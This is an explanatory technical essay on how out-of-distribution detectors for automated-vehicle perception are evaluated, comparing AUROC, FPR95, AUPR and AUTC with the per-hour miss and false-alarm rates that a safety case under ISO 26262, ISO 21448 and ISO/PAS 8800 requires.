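# Metrics for out-of-distribution detectors and the error rates a safety case needs

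## What the detector does in a vehicle and what a safety case asks of it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that compares the input of a machine-learned model with the model's training data and raises an alarm when the input looks different. In an automated vehicle, the model is usually a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects (cars, pedestrians, road signs) with their positions. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not, either because it contains an unknown type of object or because conditions have changed.

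Researchers rank out-of-distribution detectors by their scores on fixed test sets, but arguing that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads requires knowing how many dangerous perception errors the detector misses per hour of driving.

### Perception, detector and fallback

A camera delivers an image, or frame, several times a second. The perception network turns each frame into a list of objects, a planner uses the list to choose a path and speed, and low-level controllers steer and brake. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call these stages sense, understand, decide and act. In the simplest arrangement, the planner works only from the network's list, so if the list leaves out a pedestrian, the planned path won't account for that person.

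The OOD detector runs alongside the network on the same frame. It computes a single number, the score, for the whole frame or for each object in it, and the score should be higher the less familiar the input is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods that sit outside the network by the data they examine. Some use the raw image. An autoencoder, for example, is a second network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. It tends to rebuild strange ones badly, so the size of the rebuilding error can serve as the score. Other methods use the activations in the perception network's hidden layers, or the confidence that comes with its output, though raw confidence is a poor guide because networks are often confident and wrong. A further group compares the camera result with another sensor, such as lidar. Somebody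 must then pick a threshold for the score. When the score passes the threshold, the alarm goes off, and otherwise the vehicle drives on as before.

A detector's alarm protects people only if it leads to a response, which engineers call the fallback. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the fallback as the driver or the automation either continuing to drive or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk when the trip cannot go on. Who must respond depends on the level of automation. Up to level 2 it is the driver, at level 3 it is a user who must stay ready to take over, and at levels 4 and 5 it is the system itself.

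The two usual responses, handing over to a human and emergency braking, both carry risks. A handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. Some causes have milder remedies, such as software that removes haze from a foggy image or a backup camera that replaces a broken one. Neither helps with an object of unknown type, because the network has no correct label for it even in a clean image. Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, propose that the vehicle should consider a minimal risk condition after a sequence of novel inputs. Under such a rule, a single frame above the threshold does not trigger an intervention, so the number of single-frame alarms no longer equals the number of interventions.

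Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on what it is compared with. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) for which its developer designed it. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show that this domain differs from what the training data cover. For a vehicle built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may never have been learned by the model if only a handful of training images contain it. A check that the vehicle is on an approved road in approved weather would therefore miss the problem with the rare sign, which is one reason for having an OOD detector as well. Ferreira and colleagues give further cases: a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs, pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer,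 and an overturned truck.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new type of road sign that requires vehicles to stop. If the perception network does not recognise the sign, the vehicle may drive through. If the network confuses it with another sign that also requires a stop, the vehicle stops and no harm results. Only the first is a hazardous error, meaning a perception error that could lead to harm in the situation where it occurs. Familiar inputs can produce hazardous errors too, so safety engineers often speak more broadly of a monitor, which is any runtime component that rejects perception outputs as unsafe, and treat the OOD detector as one kind of monitor.

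### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Throughout, "positive" means a case that should raise an alarm, and "negative" means one that should not. Some papers do the reverse and call ID inputs positive; their figures are converted below, and each conversion is noted. Each case either gets an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented counts for a test with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives.

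| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm needed (positive)** | Hit: 180 | Miss: 20 |
| **No alarm needed (negative)** | False alarm: 50 | Correct silence: 950 |

In the overturned truck example, a hit means that the score passes the threshold while the truck is still far enough ahead for the vehicle to brake. The fallback then starts and the vehicle slows down. An alarm that comes too late for braking may still be counted as a hit, but it doesn't provide the safety benefit of one. In a miss, the network overlooks the truck or labels it as something harmless, the detector raises no alarm, and the vehicle continues at speed on a wrong description of the road.

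In a false alarm, the vehicle brakes or calls on the driver for no reason in ordinary traffic. This is a safety problem as well as a discomfort. ISO's examples of hazardous behaviour include an automated emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. A fallback that brakes after a false alarm has the same physical effect on the car behind. Frequent false alarms also take the automated function out of service, and Ferreira and colleagues hold that an evaluation of a monitor must establish high availability as well as safety and computing time. The fourth outcome, correct silence, should occur in nearly all frames of nearly all trips.

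Three rates summarise the table:

- Recall is the share of positives that get an alarm: 180 / 200, or 90 per cent.
- The miss rate is the share of positives that get none: 20 / 200, or 10 per cent. Recall and miss rate always add up to one.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of negatives that get an alarm: 50 / 1,000, or 5 per cent.

All of them depend on the threshold. The detector raises an alarm whenever its score *s* is at least the threshold *t*. Recall is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* for a positive, and the false alarm rate is the same probability for a negative. Lowering *t* can raise both rates but can't reduce either. A detector with *t* set below every possible score has perfect recall but is useless, because its false alarm rate is 100 per cent. A recall figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The detector's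 operating point is its miss rate and false alarm rate at the threshold used in service, here 10 and 5 per cent.

Research papers mostly report AUROC and FPR95, which may not describe how the detector performs at the threshold used in the vehicle. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that gives 95 per cent recall on the test set.

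### The safety case and the three ISO documents

A safety case uses documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. According to Hodge and colleagues, its developers start from the whole system's safety requirements, work out how each machine-learned component could contribute to a hazard, and set requirements for each component. Someone must then approve the case before deployment, and the operator must keep it valid for as long as the system runs. If a vehicle has an OOD detector, its safety case will include a claim about how rarely the detector misses what it needs to catch. Three ISO documents provide the framework for that claim, and the role of numbers differs considerably among them.

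The oldest framework, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor, a memory fault or a software bug. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises its risk rating. Engineers classify each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can still avert the harm). Together, these classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or the label QM (quality management) if the risk is too low for any level. The standard also contains requirements for controlling faults, so runtime checks in general fit within it.

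But a network that runs exactly as its engineers built it and still overlooks a pedestrian has no fault in this sense. A hardware failure rate from an ISO 26262 analysis therefore cannot stand in for a detector's miss rate, and a low rating proves little about perception. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm illustrate the second point with a desk exercise, without field data, on a hands-off driving feature that switches on where it should not. In their fault-based analysis, they rated the event QM because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. When they assessed the same feature for insufficient performance, they found that a gap in what the perception model had learned could create a hazard, with severe injuries possible.

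ISO 21448 covers insufficient performance that occurs without a fault, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes and notes that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Two of the standard's terms matter most when justifying an error rate.

ISO defines an acceptance criterion as one that represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It may be qualitative or quantitative. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a level of one accident per X kilometres. A developer derives the second from traffic statistics, and the standard gives no value for X.

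A validation target is a value the developer uses as evidence that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. One criterion may need several targets. According to *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, the criterion is commonly an acceptable number of fatalities, injuries or cases of property damage over a given time or distance, and the target is the amount of driving needed to show that the vehicle meets it.

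The developer has to derive X, and Abbaspour and colleagues list the principles in use for doing so. A new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces; its benefits should outweigh the new risks it brings; the developer should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable; and the technology should not add noticeably to the mortality that people already face. Developers then break the overall criterion down into measurable targets for separate classes of scenario. An OOD detector's permitted rate of missed hazardous errors comes from this kind of breakdown. It measures harm less directly than the overall criterion does, because many misses don't lead to an accident.

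ISO 21448 allows for runtime monitoring but does not prescribe a device. Its definition of the fallback includes a response to the detection of a functional insufficiency, so something has to detect it, and its measures for reducing risk include functional restrictions and handing over authority. Abrecht and colleagues, from the supplier Bosch, name monitoring for unseen data as one possible mitigation for the unknown stop sign. They also report that the standard requires the developer to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to run a field monitoring process once the vehicles are on the road. The organisation carries out field monitoring over months and years, so an OOD detector that reacts within a second does not meet this requirement, although its logged alarms could feed into the process.

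The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the other two to AI components. Its introduction states that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has so many applications and the field moves so fast. It calls instead for an assurance argument specific to each project. The document has subclauses on the role of quantitative targets, on metrics and threshold design, and on technical safety measures during operation, but each project has to justify its own numbers. The guidance also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a detector that is itself a trained network falls under it both as protection for another AI component and as an AI component itself.

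The next version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and a draft third edition of ISO 26262 is in circulation. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered a project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary for a new series of full standards with much the same scope as ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a technical report begun in June 2026, appears from its title to be the closest to detector metrics, but ISO's technical reports do not set requirements. For now, a developer who writes a limit on missed hazardous errors per hour into a safety case has to justify the figure, because no standard supplies one.

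### An example vehicle

This example uses an invented vehicle and invented numbers. The vehicle's camera records 10 frames per second, or 36,000 frames an hour. On average, the vehicle meets a relevant unfamiliar object once every 50 hours of driving. An object is relevant if a perception error about it could lead to harm. An encounter is one continuous meeting with one such object. Here the object stays visible for 3 seconds, so an encounter fills 30 frames.

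Fifty hours of driving produce 1.8 million frames, of which 30 show the object, or one frame in 60,000. Benchmarks don't reflect this proportion. Ferreira and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers merge two image collections with different classes and treat one as familiar and the other as novel. The proportion of novel images therefore depends on which collections the researchers combine. Recall and false alarm rate are shares within each group, so the proportion does not distort them, but for the same reason they don't measure how often anything happens on the road.

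Suppose a results table gives this vehicle's detector a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent. At 36,000 frames an hour, about 360 frames would have a false alarm every hour, perhaps in a few long bursts and perhaps scattered over the whole trip. The detector could miss one or two of the 30 frames in each encounter and still catch every object, or it could miss all 30 frames for one object in twenty. The table does not distinguish these patterns, but a safety case must, because its acceptance criterion is stated in events per hour at the one threshold that the vehicle uses on the road.

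## What AUROC and the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall measure

Many papers on OOD detection report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, alongside AUROC and FPR95. Researchers compute all three from a score for each test image and a label that marks the image as ID or OOD. The label doesn't record whether the perception network got the image wrong, so these metrics don't measure the network's errors.

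### Ten scores worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives five OOD images the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.30, and five ID images the scores 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The OOD images are the positives. The table shows the recall and the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered one score at a time.

| Threshold | Image with this score | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | OOD | 20% | 0% |
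| 0.90 | OOD | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | OOD | 60% | 0% |
| 0.60 | ID | 60% | 20% |
| 0.50 | ID | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | ID | 60% | 60% |
| 0.35 | OOD | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | OOD | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | ID | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | ID | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at all these thresholds. Here it rises to 60 per cent recall with no false alarms, stays flat while three ID images raise alarms, rises to 100 per cent and then stays flat to the right-hand edge. AUROC is the area under the curve. Each ID image adds a strip one fifth wide and as high as the recall at that point, so the area is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 + 1) = 0.76.

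Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The three highest OOD scores are each higher than all five ID scores, which gives 15 pairs, and 0.35 and 0.30 are each higher than two ID scores, which adds 4. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, or 0.76. AUROC is thus the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives a formula for this count in which a tie counts as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, though many papers multiply the result by 100.

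AUPR replaces the false alarm rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A common way to compute it is to lower the threshold, record the precision each time it reaches another OOD image, and average these values. In the example the values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/7 and 5/8, which average 0.84. If the test set held ten copies of every ID image, the last two values would drop to 4/34 and 5/35 and AUPR to 0.65, while AUROC would stay at 0.76. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which evaluates detectors pixel by pixel on road scenes, notes that the precision-recall curve leaves out the true negatives, the ID inputs that correctly raise no alarm.

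The false positive rate at fixed recall is the share of ID images that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch a chosen share of OOD images. Five OOD images are too few to measure 95 per cent recall, so this example uses 80 per cent, or four out of five. To catch four, the threshold has to drop to 0.35, where three of the five ID images also raise an alarm, so the false positive rate is 60 per cent. FPR95 is the same calculation at 95 per cent recall on a larger set. With 1,000 OOD images, the threshold has to catch 950.

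### Two quantities that share the name FPR95

Many papers treat the ID images as the positives. Recall is then the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD image that it accepts. With the same ten scores, accepting 80 per cent of the ID images means raising an alarm for one of the five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. The detector then accepts the two OOD images that score 0.35 and 0.30. The false positive rate at 80 per cent recall is now two out of five, or 40 per cent, although the detector and its scores have not changed.

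| | OOD images are positive | ID images are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 95% | Share of OOD images caught | Share of ID images accepted |
| Reported as FPR95 | False alarm rate | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
| Scores that set the threshold | OOD test scores | ID scores |
| Ten-score example, at 80% | 60% | 40% |

Both definitions go back to well-known early papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, defines the false positive rate as the probability that an OOD example is classified as ID. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it as the probability that an ID example is classified as OOD. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted about a dozen papers by the definition they use and found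 that the papers cite one another but switch between definitions with no mention of the change.

Recent papers still disagree on which errors FPR95 counts. In the small field of OOD detection on graphs (data made of nodes and links), *Text Meets Topology* (2025) counts OOD samples taken for ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) count ID samples taken for OOD. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples taken for ID but then describes it as a measure of false alarms, although under that definition it measures missed detections.

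Which class counts as positive matters a great deal for a safety case. When OOD images are the positives, the miss rate is 5 per cent because the researchers chose it. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes the procedure, in which researchers assume that a given percentage of the OOD test examples must be caught and calculate the threshold from that. Nobody can calculate a threshold this way for objects the vehicle has yet to meet. *MorphSNN* (2026) calls this version of FPR95 a "critical operational safety metric", but the metric only measures the false alarm rate at a miss rate set using the test examples, so it provides no evidence about misses.

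When ID images are the positives, FPR95 is a miss rate, and the developer can set the threshold from ordinary driving data alone. Choosing 95 per cent recall fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. The example vehicle from the previous section processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it would raise false alarms in about 1,800 of them.

The most reliable way to tell which version a paper reports is to check what the 95 per cent refers to. The figure is a miss rate if the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of ID samples, and a false alarm rate if it is set to detect 95 per cent of anomalies. A statement about which class is positive is weaker evidence. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, declares OOD samples positive but measures FPR95 at the point where 95 per cent of the ID data are correctly classified. With OOD as the positive class, the false positive rate at that point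 would be 5 per cent for every detector, so the reported figure must be a miss rate. If a paper mentions only a "95 per cent true positive rate" and names no class, the reader has to check the evaluation code or recompute the number from the raw scores.

Some papers avoid the ambiguity by using another name. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) explains that the true negative rate at 95 per cent true positive rate is 100 per cent minus FPR95. When ID samples are the positives, this is the share of OOD inputs the detector catches. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the same quantity more plainly as TPR5, the recall on OOD samples when the false alarm rate is 5 per cent.

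AUPR also depends on which class is called positive, so careful papers report AUPR-In and AUPR-Out separately. AUROC doesn't, because switching the positive class doesn't change whether a pair of images is ranked correctly.

### Equal AUROC and unequal detectors

Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can miss very different shares of OOD images at the same false alarm rate. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared existing scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and cats. They averaged the results over six OOD test sets and ran each trial five times. Using the network's highest class probability as its confidence gave an AUROC of 91.63, and using its highest raw output, before conversion to probabilities, gave 92.61. The paper treats ID samples as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images missed when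 5 per cent of ID images raise false alarms. That share was 50.00 per cent for the probability method and 35.09 per cent for the raw-output method.

Cheng and colleagues also found that AUROC swings sharply in the last stage of training, while the network's classification accuracy barely changes. Two versions of a network saved a short time apart can therefore differ in how well they detect OOD inputs. A published score applies only to the network the researchers tested, so a developer who retrains the network has to measure again.

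Another criticism of AUROC is that it can hide differences in how models' scores are distributed. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated the scores of nine imaginary models in three groups of three. Within each group, the AUROCs agree to four decimal places, but the histograms of the scores look quite different.

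The models in the first group have a perfect AUROC. Model 1 has a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores, but in model 2 the two sets almost touch, so a slightly misplaced threshold would badly degrade the result. The second group has an AUROC above 95 per cent. Nearly all of model 4's scores are close together, so a threshold slightly too low would flag many ordinary inputs, and one slightly too high would miss a large share of the OOD inputs. The third group has an AUROC of almost 85 per cent. Model 7 spreads its ID scores evenly over the whole range, so no threshold works well, yet it has the best AUPR-Out in its group.

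The histograms don't show whether crowded scores are a danger. Replacing each of the ten scores *s* in the hand calculation with 0.50 + *s*/100 puts them all between 0.501 and 0.5095. Their order is unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.76, and every combination of recall and false alarm rate in the table is still available at some threshold. A developer who rescales the threshold along with the scores gets the same alarms.

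The narrow range does harm only if scores on the road shift from scores in the test by an amount comparable to the gap, for instance because of a new camera or a wet lens. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues are right that a perfect AUROC proves only that at least one good threshold exists for the test images. Only data from changed conditions can show whether that threshold stays good, and they leave open whether wider separation makes detection more robust.

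### One threshold for every test set

They also object, more practically, to how researchers use the threshold. A typical paper tests one network against several OOD collections and treats each as a separate task. When researchers set the threshold from the OOD scores, as they do for FPR95 with OOD images as positives, it changes from one collection to the next. A vehicle has one threshold and can't adjust it for the kind of unfamiliar object about to appear.

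Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect on two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN slightly alters each input, rescales the outputs of an already trained network and uses the highest class probability as its score. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes the network itself so that its last layer preserves distances between inputs, and computes an uncertainty score there. The OOD test images came from tinyImageNet (everyday objects), LSUN (rooms and outdoor scenes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The researchers first used the CIFAR-10 scores alone to set a threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms, and kept it for all three OOD sets. They then repeated the test with a threshold that balanced misses and false alarms on a separate validation set, CIFAR-100. That threshold gave 19.56 per cent false alarms for ODIN and 16.22 per cent for SNGP.

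| Detector | OOD images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | tinyImageNet | 99.11 | 4.30% | 0.46% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 97.89 | 11.40% | 1.88% |
| ODIN | SVHN | 89.90 | 50.92% | 17.00% |
| SNGP | tinyImageNet | 97.38 | 14.11% | 3.19% |
| SNGP | LSUN | 99.09 | 5.02% | 0.89% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 99.06 | 4.95% | 0.77% |

With its threshold set to give 5 per cent false alarms, ODIN missed half of the SVHN house numbers. If the threshold had been tuned on SVHN to make the miss rate equal the false alarm rate, both would have been 18.51 per cent. A paper that tuned the threshold this way would have made ODIN look much better than anyone could expect it to be in use.

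The ranking of the two detectors also depends on the images. SNGP missed about a tenth as many SVHN images as ODIN, but more than three times as many from tinyImageNet. Many results tables print an average, which would hide this difference across the three sets. Someone arguing for a miss rate on overturned trucks and loose cargo can't rely on a low miss rate on the house numbers in SVHN.

The experiment tested only one trained network per detector and used small images, none of them from a vehicle's camera, and the researchers state that they did not intend to compare the two methods. The particular percentages are not evidence about driving, but the variation is still relevant. At a fixed threshold, the same detector's miss rate ranged from 4 to 51 per cent, depending only on which OOD images it received.

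### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a new metric that rewards separation, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. One plots the false alarm rate against the threshold, plots the miss rate against the threshold, and takes the area under each. AUTC is the average of the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the false alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2

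A lower AUTC is better, and a detector that gives every ID input a 0 and every OOD input a 1 has an AUTC of 0. A detector that doesn't separate the classes gets 0.5, and one that gives every ID input a 1 and every OOD input a 0 gets 1. By this measure, models 1 and 6 stand out as the best of the nine imaginary models, and model 4 comes last despite its AUROC of over 95 per cent.

The area under the false alarm curve is the average ID score, because an ID image with a score of 0.6 raises a false alarm at every threshold from 0 up to 0.6. By the same reasoning, the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average OOD score. In the ten-score example the averages are 0.36 and 0.67, so AUTC is (0.36 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.345. Squeezing the scores into the range around 0.50 raises AUTC to 0.498, close to the value for a useless detector, even though the detector still raises the same alarms.

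The paper acknowledges this sensitivity to rescaling and several other limits. AUTC favours scores near 0 and 1, which conflicts with the aim of making the score equal the actual probability that an input is OOD. It also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so the paper recommends reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. Because AUTC, like AUROC, covers all thresholds, the paper also recommends reporting the miss rate and false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, chosen without using the final OOD test sets.

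Their own results on tinyImageNet give a stronger reason for caution. SNGP has the better AUTC (26.42 per cent against 33.57 for ODIN), yet at 5 per cent false alarms it misses 14.11 per cent of the images, while ODIN misses only 4.30. AUTC is built from two averages, so it barely reflects the few OOD inputs with unusually low scores, which are the ones a detector misses. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on arc welding, cites AUTC because the choice of threshold is critical in real applications. That concern is sound, but AUTC doesn't give a result for any particular threshold.

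### Ranking and alarms in a simulated lander

The tests so far use unconnected photographs. In a moving machine, an alarm also has to come in time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this along with AUROC and FPR95 in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They used LunarLander, a simple simulation in which software trained through trial and reward lands a spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors on 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of disturbance, such as sensor noise, delayed readings and a stuck engine control, with 20 runs for each. A run lasts up to 500 steps and the disturbance begins at step 166, which leaves at most 334 steps to notice it.

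OOD steps are the positives, so FPR95 is a false alarm rate. To calculate it, the researchers compared scores after the disturbance began with scores from the same steps of an undisturbed run. They measured detection delay separately, using a threshold set beforehand on normal data, and recorded a delay of the full 334 steps for runs with no alarm. The table shows four of the nine disturbances, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC.

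| Disturbance | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in all readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine control | State density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Altered response to movement | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| The same alteration, growing slowly | Prediction error | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

The state-density detector gives a high score to states that were rare in the normal runs. The prediction-error detector learns to forecast the next state and scores how far off the forecast was. Their AUROCs are almost equal on the stuck control and the altered response. But to catch 95 per cent of the disturbed steps, the density detector would raise an alarm in half of the normal steps, and the prediction-error detector in about a sixth. The density detector has the shorter delay, at 45 steps against 297.

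Mittag and colleagues attribute the long delay to the threshold. They had set the prediction-error detector's threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data, so most disturbed steps did not trigger an alarm even though they scored higher than their normal counterparts. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones. Three other detectors had mean FPR95 values between 74 and 81 per cent, although their AUROC remained useful for some disturbances. One of them, based on statistical distance from the average normal state, reached an AUROC of 0.889 on the stuck control.

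A detector can have a high AUROC because it responds to a difference other than the one it is meant to detect. One detector, based on how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 when researchers compared steps after the onset of a disturbance with steps before it. In runs without any disturbance, its AUROC was still 0.812 on the same comparison, because its scores tend to rise towards the end of every run. When the researchers compared only steps at the same point in time, its AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, which shows that it had mostly been distinguishing late steps from early ones. A driving test could inflate AUROC in the same way if all the unfamiliar objects appeared at dusk and all the familiar ones at noon.

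Mittag and colleagues used one simulated environment with eight state readings and no camera, and they present the numbers as a worked example of their framework. The numbers show that a detector can order scores well and still raise its alarm too late or far too often, but they don't predict how any detector will perform on a road.

### How far the defence of AUROC reaches

Researchers have good reasons for using AUROC. Someone who invents a detector doesn't know whether it will be used in a car, a hospital or a factory, and each would need a different threshold. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) argues that a threshold-independent metric keeps an evaluation from being biased by one decision boundary. AUROC is also the standard metric on the public leaderboard of OpenOOD, the main benchmark for OOD detection in images. The benchmark's founding paper, *OpenOOD* (2022), already used it as the main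 metric. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, which Becktor and colleagues count as an advantage, so two laboratories with different proportions of OOD images can compare results.

AUROC works fairly well for choosing between detectors. In the lander experiment, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95 for eight of the nine disturbances. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every false alarm rate, the first detector is better at any threshold, and AUROC will rank the two correctly.

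When two detectors' ROC curves cross, a developer who chooses by AUROC can pick the worse detector for a given false alarm rate. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the method based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 76.64, against 74.36 for a method based on distance in the network's hidden layers. But at 5 per cent false alarms, the probability method missed 80.03 per cent of the OOD images and the distance method missed 71.97 per cent. Both differences are larger than the spread over repeated runs.

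AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the average recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent. A vehicle can use only the lowest of these rates. A detector that raises an alarm in 40 per cent of ordinary frames is useless on the road, but AUROC gives recall at that rate the same weight as recall at 0.1 per cent.

How little AUROC guarantees at a low false alarm rate can be worked out exactly. Call the false alarm rate *f*. To the left of *f* the curve can't be higher than the recall at *f*, and to the right it can't be higher than 1. It follows that

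miss rate at *f* ≤ (1 − AUROC) / *f*

For ODIN on tinyImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.9911, the miss rate at 5 per cent false alarms can be at most (1 − 0.9911) / 0.05, or 17.8 per cent. The measured miss rate was 4.30 per cent. On LSUN the limit is 42.2 per cent and the measured rate was 11.40 per cent. On SVHN the AUROC is 0.8990 and the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so the AUROC doesn't rule out any miss rate.

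At stricter false alarm rates, a detector with a very high AUROC can still miss every OOD image. If 1 per cent of ordinary images score higher than every OOD image and the rest score lower, AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches nothing at any false alarm rate below 1 per cent. In the example vehicle, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent still means 36 falsely flagged frames an hour. AUROC must exceed 0.999 to rule out the possibility that the detector misses every OOD image at that rate. Real detectors usually do much better than this worst case, but a safety case can't rely on that when recall at a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate can be measured directly.

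AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, which has caused some confusion. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare and recommends AUPR for such cases. Readers go wrong when they infer from a high AUROC that a detector's alarms are trustworthy. AUPR depends on how rare OOD inputs are in the test set, which may differ greatly from how rare they are in use. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one OOD example for every five ID examples, while the example vehicle sees one relevant OOD frame in 60,000, so an AUPR from such a test does not apply to the road.

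AUROC still depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose, as ODIN's drop from 99.11 to 89.90 shows, and on what they count as a case. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for networks that locate objects, questions whether AUROC and FPR95 are enough for safety-critical use, since neither metric counts an unknown object that the network fails to detect.

The recall at a fixed false alarm rate, as in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, is the published metric closest to what a developer needs, because the developer can set the threshold from ID data and the result gives a miss rate. The false alarm rate is usually fixed at 5 per cent, which suits comparisons between papers but would mean 1,800 false alarm frames an hour in a vehicle. If the vehicle can tolerate only 36, the developer needs the recall at 0.1 per cent, which cannot be worked out from AUROC or the recall at 5 per cent.

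## Deciding which errors the detector has to catch

A miss rate depends on which cases count as positives. The benchmarks discussed so far count every OOD image, but a developer needs to catch the perception errors that could hurt someone. Evaluations use three kinds of positives, often without separating them: inputs unlike the training data, inputs on which the network is wrong, and wrong outputs that are dangerous in their situation.

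### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and dangerous outputs

The three sets overlap only in part, so a driving scene can fall into any of six groups.

| | Input resembles the training data | Input does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Network correct** | A car ahead in daylight, found and labelled correctly | A pedestrian in heavy snow, found by a network that never saw snow in training |
| **Network wrong, no danger** | A missed car behind the vehicle, driving the other way | A horse in a fenced field, labelled as a cow |
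| **Network wrong, danger** | A missed pedestrian in ordinary clothes, stepping off the kerb | A missed overturned truck in the vehicle's lane |

A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm for everything in the right-hand column, but a safety case needs alarms for the bottom row. The truck is in both, so the detector correctly raises an alarm for it. The detector also interrupts the drive for the snowy pedestrian and the horse, and it raises no alarm for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

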